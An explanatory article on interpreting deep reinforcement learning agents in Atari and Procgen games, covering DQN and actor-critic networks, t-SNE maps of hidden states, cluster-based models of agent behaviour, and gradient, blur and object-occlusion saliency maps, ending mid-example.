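# Feature visualization and saliency studies of Atari and Procgen agents

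## The agents, the games and the questions asked of them

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act in an environment. The network chooses actions, the environment returns a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the reward. Video games became a standard test bed for the method in the 2010s because they take little compute to run and come with a score. Studies that try to understand the trained agents often use games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, or Procgen, a 2019 set of 16 games in which a program generates new levels at random.

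An agent that plays one of these games well is a neural network, stored as a list of perhaps two million numbers. No programmer told it what a ball or an enemy is, and the numbers are unlabeled. Since 2015 researchers have tried to find out what these networks respond to and why they act as they do, mostly with tools first built for image classifiers. Feature visualization produces or selects images that strongly excite some part of a network. A saliency map, also called a heatmap, scores how much each region of the input affects a chosen output. Researchers still disagree about how much these pictures explain, and the answer depends largely on how the agents and the games work.

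### Basic terms

Breakout and Pong are simple enough to illustrate all the basic terms. In Breakout the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In Pong two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. The value and Q-value examples below come from *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), which gave the deep Q-network (DQN) its standard form.

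| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything that determines what the game does next | In Pong, the positions and velocities of the ball and paddles, plus whatever else the console's memory holds |
| Action | One joystick input | In Breakout: left, right, fire or nothing |
| Reward | The change in score after an action | In Pong, +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one |
| Discounting | Shrinking a future reward by a factor γ for each step of delay | With γ = 0.99, a Pong point 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 |
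| Policy | The function that turns an observation into a probability for each action | In Pong, "up" 88%, "down" 12% |
| Value | The discounted future reward the agent can expect from the current state | In Breakout, about 17 while the ball clears the lowest bricks, above 23 once it has broken through the wall |
| Q-value | The same estimate for one particular action, with usual play afterwards | In Pong, as the ball approaches, "down" falls to −0.9 because it would miss the ball |
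| Advantage | Q-value minus value | If the value at that moment is 0.7, "down" has an advantage of −1.6 |
| Logits | Raw scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities | In Pong, logits of 2 for "up" and 0 for "down" give the 88% and 12% above |

Value, Q-value and advantage are all defined using the discounted return, $R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, the discounted sum of rewards from now to the end of the game. Value is the average return from a given state, and a Q-value is the average return from that state once the first action is fixed. The Breakout figures are in clipped rewards rather than points, because DQN clips every reward to between −1 and 1 during training. A brick worth seven points therefore counts the same as a brick worth one.

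### One frame through a DQN

The console draws a Breakout screen of 210 × 160 pixels, in a palette of 128 colours, 60 times a second. Before the network receives the picture, a fixed program takes the larger of each pixel's values in the current frame and the one before. It does this because the console could show only a few moving objects at once, so some games draw certain objects on alternate frames. The program then converts the result to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 × 84 pixels. The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats that action on the frames in between.

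A single picture cannot show which way the ball is moving, so the program stacks the four most recent pictures into a block of 84 × 84 × 4 numbers. Such a stack spans 16 frames of play, or roughly a quarter of a second, according to *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019).

The block passes through three convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. Each filter produces a map, or channel, of where its pattern occurs. The first layer of the 2015 network has 32 filters of 8 × 8 that move four pixels at a time, which gives 32 maps of 20 × 20. The second has 64 filters of 4 × 4 and gives maps of 9 × 9, and the third has 64 filters of 3 × 3 and gives maps of 7 × 7. The last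 maps still roughly preserve the layout of the screen, because each number in them depends on one patch of 36 × 36 pixels in the input.

The next layer is dense. Each of its 512 units connects to all 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 numbers, so the spatial layout is lost. Researchers usually call these 512 activations the agent's "last hidden layer". A final layer combines them into one Q-value for each of the game's 4 to 18 actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, apart from a small share of random moves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same layer sizes in its code for an Atari network.

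DQN learns by correcting its own predictions. After an action $a$ in state $s$ brings reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, the algorithm forms a target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

and nudges the weights so that $Q(s,a)$ moves towards $y$. It computes the target with an older copy of the network and draws past moves at random from a store of the last million frames; both devices keep the training stable. Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 49 games, on 50 million frames apiece, about 38 days of play. For interpretation, what matters is that the only pressure on the hidden layers is to predict reward. If some unit comes to respond to the ball, it does so because that helped the prediction.

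### Actor-critic agents

Most later studies instead examine actor-critic agents, in which the actor outputs a policy and the critic outputs a value estimate. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced A3C, which typically uses one convolutional network with a softmax output for the policy and a single linear output for the value. The two outputs share all earlier layers.

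During training, the critic's value estimates are used to calculate the advantage. *Collaborative Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines this as the sum of discounted rewards over a short run of play, plus the discounted value estimate of the state where the run stops, minus the value estimate of the state where it began. Suppose a Pong agent presses "up" when its estimate is 0.3, and ten steps later nobody has scored but the estimate has risen to 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.99, the advantage is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.8 − 0.3, or about 0.42. Because the advantage is positive, the algorithm makes "up" more probable in that situation.

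*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul et al., 2018) uses an actor-critic network that takes a single 80 × 80 frame at each step, whereas DQN takes a stack of frames. The frame passes through four small convolutional layers and then a 256-unit LSTM, which carries information from one frame to the next and so lets the agent detect motion. For a game with n actions, the network outputs n logits and one value.

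When an agent outputs both a policy and a value estimate, each may have a different explanation at the same moment. A patch of the screen may change the value estimate a great deal and barely affect the policy. In Breakout, for example, when the agent tunnels through one side of the wall to get the ball behind it, the critic can respond to the tunnel while the actor responds to the ball and paddle. Readers of a heatmap therefore need to know which output it describes.

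### Atari games repeat themselves

Researchers run the Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment, a software platform from 2013 that wraps an emulator of the console and gives the agent the screen and the score for any of some 60 games. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the original console had no source of randomness, so in almost every game the same start followed by the same joystick inputs leads to exactly the same outcome.

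An agent can therefore score well without responding to the screen at all. To show this, some of the same researchers had built an algorithm, the Brute, that keeps a tree of every history it has encountered and replays the best one found so far, with occasional random departures. In an earlier evaluation it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues then added "sticky actions": at each step, with probability 0.25, the emulator ignores the new input and repeats the previous one. The Brute's average score fell from 1,432 to 148 in the shooting game Space Invaders and from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix. DQN's average went from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders and from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix.

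Sticky actions have since become common. The software framework *Dopamine* (2018) uses them by default; in its tests they usually lowered scores but kept the ranking of the two agents compared. The result for DQN shows that it was not repeating a fixed sequence of moves in those games, but it does not show which parts of the screen DQN was reacting to, or whether a human player would use the same parts.

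### CoinRun and Procgen

Sticky actions add randomness to an agent's actions, but the game stays the same. Breakout has the same wall each time, so we can't tell from a high score whether the agent has learned a skill or memorized one situation. Procedural generation addresses this by having a program build each level from a random seed.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a side-scrolling platform game, to measure generalization. The character starts at the far left, and the only reward comes from collecting a single coin at the far right. Walls, platforms and boxes lie between them, and the character dies if it touches a stationary buzzsaw, an enemy walking left and right, or the lava at the bottom of a chasm. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. The seed determines the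 level's difficulty (1 to 3), the number and size of its sections, and the frequency of obstacles.

The agent receives a 64 × 64 colour image centred on the character. A single image does not show speed, so the designers painted two small squares in the upper left corner whose shades encode horizontal and vertical velocity. A heatmap that highlights this corner might look faulty to a newcomer, but the agent would be using the velocity information there.

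Because the levels are practically endless, the researchers could train on one set and test on another. They used two networks, one with DQN's three convolutional layers and a deeper one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved after 256 million steps of training.

| Training levels | DQN-style network: training / new levels | IMPALA network: training / new levels |
|---|---|---|
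| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both agents play those levels almost perfectly but fail a third of the time on new ones. Procgen extends the design to 16 games, including a slightly different version of CoinRun. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recommends training on 500 levels per game and testing on others, and reports heavy overfitting in most games. In a few, the gap between training and test performance is small only because the agent plays badly on both sets of levels.

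Testing on new levels cannot detect an agent's reliance on features that every level shares, because the new levels come from the same generator as the old ones. For instance, the coin always lies at the far right, so an agent that only runs right and dodges hazards would pass.

### On the screen, in the network, behind the action

Studies of these agents ask three questions and often let the answer to one stand in for another. Take the ball in Pong.

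1. Is the information in the input? The ball's position is there in the pixels, and its direction is there if the agent receives several frames.
2. Does the network represent it? That is, do some hidden activations vary with the ball's position, so that an observer could read the position off them?
3. Does it cause the action? If the ball were elsewhere and everything else stayed the same, would the agent press a different button?

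A yes to one of these questions does not answer the next. In Breakout the displayed score rises as bricks disappear, so the last hidden layer might vary with the score only because it tracks bricks. Even a unit that does respond to the digits may have no effect on the action, if the weights after it cancel its contribution. Recording the network's activity is enough to answer the second question. The third requires an intervention, which means changing one thing and observing what the agent then does.

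A passage from Greydanus and colleagues shows how easily the questions merge. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time. They made heatmaps by blurring one small spot of the current frame at a time and measuring how much the logits changed. While the ball approached, only the agent's own paddle scored highly. They concluded that the agent exploited the game's determinism and had overfitted to this particular opponent. That may well be right, but the blur affects only the current frame, and this agent has an LSTM, so it could have inferred the ball's course from earlier frames. A low score for the ball would then reflect ordinary anticipation. Distinguishing the two explanations would require changing the ball's path or the opponent.

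The same three questions apply to image classifiers, but the third is harder to answer for agents, partly because the reason for a move lies in what happens later. A classifier gives one answer per picture, and a person can usually point to the object that justifies it. The reward for an agent's move may arrive thousands of steps afterwards, as Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first DQN paper. For long stretches of Pong, it hardly matters which button the agent presses. It is also less clear what an explanation of an agent should cover. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of moves or a single action.

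The other difficulty is that the game's true state is in the emulator's memory, and different states can produce the same screen. An experimenter who paints over the ball changes the image but not the ball in the game, and probably creates an image that no state of the game could produce. The agent's response to it may reveal little about ordinary play.

Unlike photographs, games let an experimenter change the ball's position in memory and have the game redraw the screen.

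Studies of these agents differ mostly in how much they interfere with the agent or its game. Maps of hidden states only record activations during play and place similar ones near each other. Most heatmaps are computed from gradients or from the effect of small changes to the input image, though some agents contain an attention layer that produces a heatmap as they run. Feature visualization searches for the image that most activates a chosen unit. Stronger interventions edit the weights, vary the training levels, or change the game itself. Other studies test the explanations, either by checking numerically whether a heatmap depends on what the network learned or by measuring whether it helps people predict what an agent will do. Some researchers instead build agents that must act on named objects, such as a ball with a position and a speed, so that there is less to interpret afterwards.

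## Maps of an agent's hidden states

The least intrusive way to study an agent is to record its hidden activations while it plays and look for patterns in them. DQN's last hidden layer produces 512 numbers for each game state, so each state is a point in 512-dimensional space, which nobody can view directly. Researchers have mostly used t-SNE, an algorithm Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, to place these points on a plane so that nearby points stay close together.

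### How t-SNE draws a map

t-SNE first turns distances into probabilities. Write $x_i$ for the activations of state $i$. The algorithm centres a bell curve of width $\sigma_i$ on $x_i$ and gives every other state $j$ a share of probability that shrinks with distance:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Suppose there are only two other states, at distances 1 and 2, and $\sigma_i = 1$. The nearer state gets a probability of 0.82 and the farther one 0.18. For a set of $n$ states, the algorithm then combines each pair's probabilities in the two directions into one number, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$.

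On the plane, each state starts at a random position $y_i$. The algorithm computes a probability for each pair there too, using a curve with a heavier tail:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The heavy tail lets moderately different states lie far apart, which keeps the points from crowding into the middle. The algorithm then moves the points little by little to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

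$$KL = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The user chooses the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each state. It equals 2 raised to the entropy (in bits) of a state's neighbour probabilities, and the algorithm adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until the state's perplexity matches the chosen value. In the example with two neighbours, the perplexity is about 1.6. Typical settings lie between 5 and 50, even for maps of 100,000 states or more.

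Distances between clusters mean little on such a map, because the divergence weights each pair by $p_{ij}$. A pair with $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.01$ adds 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, to the total. A pair of distant states with $p = 0.0001$ and $q = 0.00001$ is off by the same factor but adds only about 0.0002. Correcting the distant pair would barely reduce the total, so two clusters at opposite edges of the map need not differ more than two clusters side by side. The size of a cluster is also an unreliable measure of how much its states vary, since each state has its own $\sigma_i$ and the algorithm stretches dense groups and shrinks loose ones.

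The layout also depends on chance. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) recorded nearly 25,000 states from a CoinRun agent and drew several t-SNE maps of them. The layout changed drastically when they halved the number of states, and also when they changed the random seed.

### The Space Invaders map of 2015

Mnih and colleagues made the best-known early map of a game-playing agent in their 2015 paper on DQN. They let a trained DQN play Space Invaders for two hours of game time, ran t-SNE on the last-layer activations, and coloured each point by the agent's value estimate. Screens that looked alike mostly landed close together, as did some that looked different but from which the agent expected similar rewards. For example, screens from near the end of a level lay near each other even when the bunkers that shelter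 the player differed. The researchers attributed this to bunkers mattering little by then.

The architecture guarantees part of this result. Each Q-value is a weighted sum of the 512 activations (plus a constant), so two states with nearly equal activations must have nearly equal Q-values. Any faithful map of this layer will therefore show smooth patches of colour. States with equal Q-values, however, can have very different activations. The informative part of the result is that some neighbouring states look different, which shows that training had discarded some visible differences that didn't matter for reward.

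Mnih and colleagues also mapped 30 minutes of human play together with two hours of the agent's own. The two sets of points overlapped, which they took as a sign that the representation carries over to states another player reaches, and that the agent goes through sequences of states similar to a human's.

### Reading the map game by game

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) turned this kind of picture into a procedure. They ran a trained DQN and stored 120,000 states, each with its 512 activations, Q-values, reward, action, time and screen. They reduced the activations to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis, then ran a fast approximation of t-SNE. For each game, they wrote code to extract quantities from the screen, such as the ball's position or the number of bricks left, and coloured the map by each quantity in turn. Clicking on a point showed its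 screen and a gradient-based heatmap. A three-dimensional version had arrows from each state to the next.

They looked for groups of clusters with a clear entrance and exit, which they interpreted as options. An option, or skill, is a stretch of behaviour that in effect has its own sub-goal. It is defined by the states where it can begin, a policy to follow and a rule for when it ends.

Breakout gave the clearest example. In three neighbouring clusters, the agent was carving a tunnel through the left side of the wall. The ball was heading for the tunnel in one cluster, on the right in another, and bouncing back after hitting bricks in the third. Once the agent entered this group, it stayed until the tunnel was complete, and the value estimate rose as fewer bricks remained in the way. Every path out of the group passed through a single point on the three-dimensional map and led to clusters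 in which the ball moved above or below the wall with the tunnel open. Colouring the map by time showed that the agent got stuck when few bricks were left, returning to the same states again and again while the ball bounced in a fixed pattern and hit nothing.

One small Breakout cluster came from an emulator bug that lets the ball pass through a tunnel the agent has not finished. The agent gave these states high values, like those of states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the representation follows the game's dynamics as well as its pixels. They may be right, but training the network to predict reward would produce the same result even if it learned nothing about the dynamics, because a ball above the wall breaks many bricks however it got there.

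A map of DQN's hidden states in Seaquest showed what the agent had failed to learn. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and picks up divers. Surfacing with at least one diver refills the oxygen, surfacing with none costs a life, and the large bonus requires six divers. DQN scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. The map separated states mainly by oxygen level and by whether the agent had a diver. The region with a diver contained a refuelling option, which the agent could enter at two places depending on its oxygen and which ended in a single cluster just before the agent surfaced. But having a diver did not raise the value estimate, and the agent never collected more than two divers or visited the bottom third of the screen.

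In Pacman, the clusters corresponded to the number of remaining bricks (the small items the player eats) and the player's location. The researchers inferred that the policy was based on location because the agent collected the four corner bonuses in a fixed order and at very specific times. States with a visible bonus box, worth 100 points, had low values. The researchers attributed this to reward clipping, which makes the box worth no more than a single brick.

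The maps also helped with debugging. At the start of a game DQN has no earlier frames to stack, so the program adds blank ones. These initial states formed isolated clusters with wrong value estimates, and the researchers suggested repeating the first frame instead.

### From clusters to a small model of the agent

All this required a person to design features for each game and inspect the clusters by hand. The same group at the Technion soon tried to automate this work. They started from the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a game as a set of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. An Atari game has too many states for a person to read such a model, so Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Visualizing Dynamics*, replaced the states with 20 clusters from the t-SNE map and the actions with moves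 between clusters, and drew the result as a graph over the map. This model is called a semi-aggregated MDP (SAMDP). It is "aggregated" because it merges states, and "semi" because a move can take many time steps, as in a semi-Markov process.

The clusters have to come from a suitable representation. The extended version of *Graying the black box* by Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) illustrates this with an agent that walks through a maze to a ball and then returns to its starting point. Clustering by location mixes the way out with the way back, because the two routes overlap. When the researchers mirrored the states of the return trip into a separate copy of the maze by hand, each cluster matched one part of the task. They argued that DQN learns a comparable separation for Atari games by itself.

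Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, describe the construction in most detail:

1. Represent each state by three numbers, its two map coordinates and its value estimate.
2. Group the states with K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre and then moves each centre to the average of its points. In their version the assignment also depends on the points just before and after in the same game, so that a cluster tends to hold unbroken stretches of play.
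3. Count how often the agent goes from each cluster to each other cluster, which gives the transition probabilities $P$. Ignore very brief visits and drop passages with a probability below 0.1.
4. For each passage, average the number of steps $k$ and the discounted reward $r$ collected on the way.

The model then implies a value for each cluster. In simplified form, with one $k$ and one $r$ per cluster,

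$$v_i = r_i + \gamma^{k_i} \sum_j P_{ij}\, v_j$$

or, in matrix notation, $v = (I - \gamma^k P)^{-1} r$. (All three papers print a plus sign in the matrix formula, apparently by mistake.)

Here is a toy version for Breakout, with invented numbers and γ = 0.99.

| Cluster | Steps $k$ | Reward $r$ | Where the agent goes next | Value in the model | Average DQN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carving the tunnel | 100 | 4 | Ball above wall 90%, ball lost 10% | 8.63 | 9.0 |
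| Ball above wall | 40 | 8 | Ball below wall 100% | 14.05 | 13.5 |
| Ball below wall, tunnel open | 20 | 1 | Ball above wall 70%, ball lost 30% | 9.04 | 9.5 |
| Ball lost (game over) | – | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The values come from solving the equations together. "Ball above wall" is worth 8 + 0.669 × the value of "ball below wall", and "ball below wall" is worth 1 + 0.818 × 0.7 × the value of "ball above wall". This gives 14.05 for "ball above wall" and 9.04 for "ball below wall". Carving the tunnel is then worth 4 + 0.366 × 0.9 × 14.05 = 8.63. The agent digs because most of that value comes from reaching "ball above wall" afterward.

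### Checking the model against the agent

Baram and colleagues compared the model's values with the average of DQN's own estimates in each cluster. They measured the error as the distance between the two vectors of values divided by the norm of DQN's vector, which for the toy model is about 4%. They built models with 15 to 25 clusters and different time windows, and ranked each by this error and by three measures of simplicity: how tight the clusters are, how long the agent stays in them, and how predictable its exits are. (In the toy model, "ball above wall" has a perfectly predictable exit.) They kept the configuration that ranked well on all four. None of 10,000 models with random clusters beat it on any measure, but random clusters ignore both similarity and time, so almost any sensible grouping would beat them.

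They also used the model to find the best exit from each cluster, and checked whether the agent scored more in games where it took that exit more often. It did for most clusters in Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. This is fairly weak support for the model, because games with more of the good exits will have higher scores almost by definition. In the toy model, for example, the best exit from "ball below wall" leads back above the wall and the other exit ends the game.

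The most practical test, an "eject button", estimated one set of transition probabilities from the agent's best games and another from its worst. It then monitored 60 new games and stopped any game whose transitions began to match the second set better than the first.

| Game | Average score, all games | Average score, games not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 |
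| Pacman | 230 | 241 |

The right-hand column leaves out the stopped games, so any improvement there does not come from better play. The passages between clusters give some warning of a bad game, a fair amount in Breakout and very little in Pacman. In a real application, a person or another program would take over when a game was stopped, but the researchers did not try this.

Baram and colleagues acknowledge that the model contains little about what the agent does inside a cluster, and that its skills inherit any flaws in the clustering. They also make a much larger claim, repeated in their title, that DQN learns an internal model of the game without being trained to. Their tests don't establish this, because a compact summary of what an agent does can fit well even if the network contains nothing like the summary.

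### What the maps leave open

Greydanus and colleagues objected that maps of this kind lie outside the policy and are mainly understandable to experts. Both objections are reasonable. Researchers compute the coordinates, clusters and transition probabilities after the agent has played, and none of these affects the agent's choice of action. Baram and colleagues themselves wrote that reading the earlier maps was tedious and took "an experienced eye", and even the automated version requires a reader who knows Breakout well enough to recognize a tunnel in a blurry average image.

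Still, the maps can establish facts about the agent's behaviour and what its activations encode. For example, they can show that states with similar expected reward lie together, that the agent goes through recurring phases in a regular order, and that it never enters certain situations, such as the bottom of the Seaquest screen.

The maps do not show which feature of the screen caused an action. The Seaquest map groups screens by oxygen level, but oxygen falls steadily between refuellings, so the network might respond to the oxygen bar or to something else that changes over time. An experimenter could test this by changing only the bar. The maps also do not show that the network uses the grouping. Consecutive screens look almost the same, so a network with random weights would probably also place them close together, and some of the temporal structure in these maps may come from the game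 itself. The obvious control is to draw the same map for an untrained network.

### Clustering built into the agent

Zhang and colleagues ran a version of that control and also built the clustering into the agent. They used Procgen because Atari's fixed scenery makes it hard to tell whether states cluster by meaning or just by pixels. They trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm, and added a small network that maps each state's activations to a point on a plane. Eight movable markers on that plane define the clusters, and each state belongs to the cluster of its nearest marker. The agent feeds the cluster's number back into the activations it uses to choose an action.

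The whole system trains on a combined loss:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + f\,(500\,L_{\text{map}} + L_{\text{marker}})$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the standard reinforcement learning loss. $L_{\text{map}} = -\sum p_{ij} \ln q_{ij}$ pushes distances on the plane to match distances between activations, much as t-SNE does, and $L_{\text{marker}}$ pulls each marker towards the states around it. The factor $f$ grows with the agent's score up to a maximum of 1, so clustering gets more weight as the agent plays better. After training, the map is a fixed function, so a new random seed or a smaller sample does not move any state. In the games tested, scores stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

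This answers part of Greydanus and colleagues' objection, because the cluster number is now an input to the policy. However, Zhang and colleagues report no experiment that swaps the number and records the action, so it is unclear whether the policy uses it. t-SNE leaves the activations fixed, but here training can also reduce the loss by bunching them together. The researchers count the denser clusters as an advantage, but this effect of training weakens their conclusion that deep reinforcement learning groups states by meaning on its own. Their t-SNE map of an ordinary PPO agent in CoinRun had no clear clusters.

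To see what training contributed, they compared trained and untrained versions of their agent on 50,000 states per game.

| Game | Chance of changing cluster, untrained → trained | Average pixel distance from the cluster's mean image, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 0.28 → 0.11 | 77 → 100 |
| Jumper | 0.58 → 0.22 | 105 → 110 |
| Ninja | 0.27 → 0.27 | 88 → 142 |

After training, the clusters in all three games contain screens that look less alike, which supports the idea that the grouping depends on more than pixels. Training also made the agent stay in a cluster for longer in FruitBot and Jumper, but made no difference in Ninja, a platform game in which the agent jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom. If the figures are per time step, a visit to a Ninja cluster lasts fewer than four steps on average, which is short for something the researchers liken to a human skill.

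Fifteen paid evaluators nevertheless found the clusters sensible. They watched clips sorted by cluster and rated statements such as "The clips of each cluster consistently display the same skill being performed" on a scale of 1 to 5, with average ratings from 4.1 to 4.5. They had no clips from an untrained agent or a random grouping for comparison, so the ratings show little more than that the clusters look reasonable to people.

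The clusters were most useful for generating hypotheses to test. In Ninja, the agent switched into its "touch the mushroom" cluster when the wall at the right edge of the level came into view, whether or not the mushroom was visible. In one episode the wall was there without the mushroom, and the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time without leaving the cluster. In Jumper, the agent searches a cave for a carrot with the help of a radar display. Similarly, its states fell into the "touching the carrot" clusters even when no carrot was on the screen. Zhang and colleagues then erased the carrot from a screen that contained one, and the state stayed in the same cluster. The cluster therefore does not seem to depend on the carrot, at least for that screen, and they suspect that it depends on the radar. They did not report whether the agent's action also stayed the same.

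## Heatmaps computed after training

Researchers use heatmaps to try to identify the part of the screen that led to an action, which maps of hidden states don't show. They compute heatmaps for a trained agent, one observation at a time, without changing its weights or how it plays.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) divides the methods into three groups. Gradient methods calculate the effect of a tiny change to each pixel. Perturbation methods blur or cover part of the screen, run the network again and compare the outputs. Propagation methods send the output score backward through the layers until every pixel has a share of it.

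### Gradients of the value and the advantage

Some of the earliest heatmaps for Atari agents came from Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their network has DQN's three convolutional layers, followed by two separate streams of dense layers. One stream outputs a single number $V(s)$ for the state, and the other outputs a number $A(s,a)$ for each action. The last step combines them into Q-values:

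$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big)$$

where $n$ is the number of actions. Wang and colleagues designed the split to improve scores, but it also gives a heatmap two separate things to explain.

They computed the Jacobian of each stream, meaning the derivative of its output with respect to every input pixel. If a pixel's derivative is 0.5, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.005. The heatmap shows the size of the derivative and drops its sign:

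$$|\nabla_s V(s)| \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\nabla_s A(s, a^*)|$$

where $a^*$ is the action with the largest advantage. In the racing game Enduro, the value map was bright along the road, especially at the horizon where new cars appear, and on the displayed score. The advantage map was nearly dark while the road ahead was clear and lit up when a car was immediately in front. This makes sense, because steering matters little until a collision is near, although the published evidence is two moments from one game.

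Adding the same amount to every $A(s,a)$ leaves the Q-values unchanged, because the last step subtracts the average advantage. Part of the screen could therefore have a large effect on the advantage stream's raw output and none on the agent's choice. Anyone who copies the method should take the gradient after the subtraction.

Gradients also have a more general weakness, as they describe only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose an output equals the brightness $x$ of some pixel up to a limit of 1 and stays at 1 beyond it. At $x = 3$ the derivative is zero, yet blacking out the pixel would lower the output from 1 to 0. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) write in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that gradient methods explain how an output varies locally and not the output itself.

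Greydanus and colleagues raised another objection, that the derivative treats each pixel as free to change by itself, while in a game a ball moves as a block. A step in the direction of the gradient usually leads to a speckled image that the game would never draw. They also found the heatmaps hard to read, which led them to develop their own method.

### Blurring one spot at a time

Their method asks how much the output changes when the agent can't see one spot clearly. It first blurs a copy of the current frame $I_t$ with a Gaussian filter of width 3, which gives $A(I_t)$. (This $A$ is an image, not an advantage.) It then mixes the original and the blurred copy:

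$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $M(i,j)$ is a Gaussian with a variance of 25, centred at $(i,j)$. If it peaks at 1, it falls to about 0.6 five pixels away and 0.14 ten pixels away, so only the area around the point is blurred.

The network then processes the altered frame, with all earlier frames unchanged. Write $\pi_u$ for the logits on the normal frames and $\pi_u'$ for the logits after the blur. The scores for the actor and the critic are

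$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_u - \pi_u' \rVert^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}(V - V')^2$$

The method repeats this at every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarges the result to full size. Greydanus and colleagues show the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red.

They chose a blur because covering a spot with a grey square, an older technique for image classifiers, adds edges and a colour that were not in the image. Blurring the ball in Pong smears its few pixels over a wider area, which should make the agent less certain where the ball is. They also point out that the score approximates a gradient in the direction of the blur, and they think the maps are easier to read because this direction has a visual meaning.

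Blurring the middle of a large, evenly coloured area leaves it unchanged, so its saliency score is zero even if the agent relies on it. The method therefore favours small objects and edges. Its scores also have no sign, so a bright spot could count for or against the chosen action.

### Covering whole objects

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, wanted heatmaps made of things a player would recognize. They had computed a gradient map for an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. The map showed a vague bright region but did not make clear why the agent turned right.

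They therefore scored objects instead of pixels. Their program finds the objects by template matching: it slides a small picture of a ghost, say, across the screen and records where the two match closely. It then paints over one object with the background colour and runs the network on the new screen $s_o$. The object's score is

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

where $a$ is the chosen action. For example, if the Q-value falls from 12 to 9 when a cherry disappears, the cherry scores +3, which makes it a "good" object. If the Q-value rises to 14 when a ghost disappears, the ghost scores −2 and is a "bad" one. Iyer and colleagues put the cost at $2k$ runs of the network for $k$ objects. In fact $k + 1$ would do, since the unaltered screen gives the same Q-value every time.

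The signed score is easier to interpret than a bright region, but someone has to supply a template image of every object in advance, and anything without a template gets no score. A tunnel in Breakout, for example, is a gap in the wall, and it is unclear what its template would be.

### A large score without a change of action

A small example shows how these scores can mislead. Suppose an agent has three actions with logits (2.0, 0.5, −1.0), which the softmax turns into probabilities of 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%. Blurring some spot changes the logits to (1.2, 0.9, −0.8). The differences are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.2, so Greydanus and colleagues' score is

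$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.64 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.42$$

The probability of the first action falls to 53.3%, so the spot does matter to the agent's choice.

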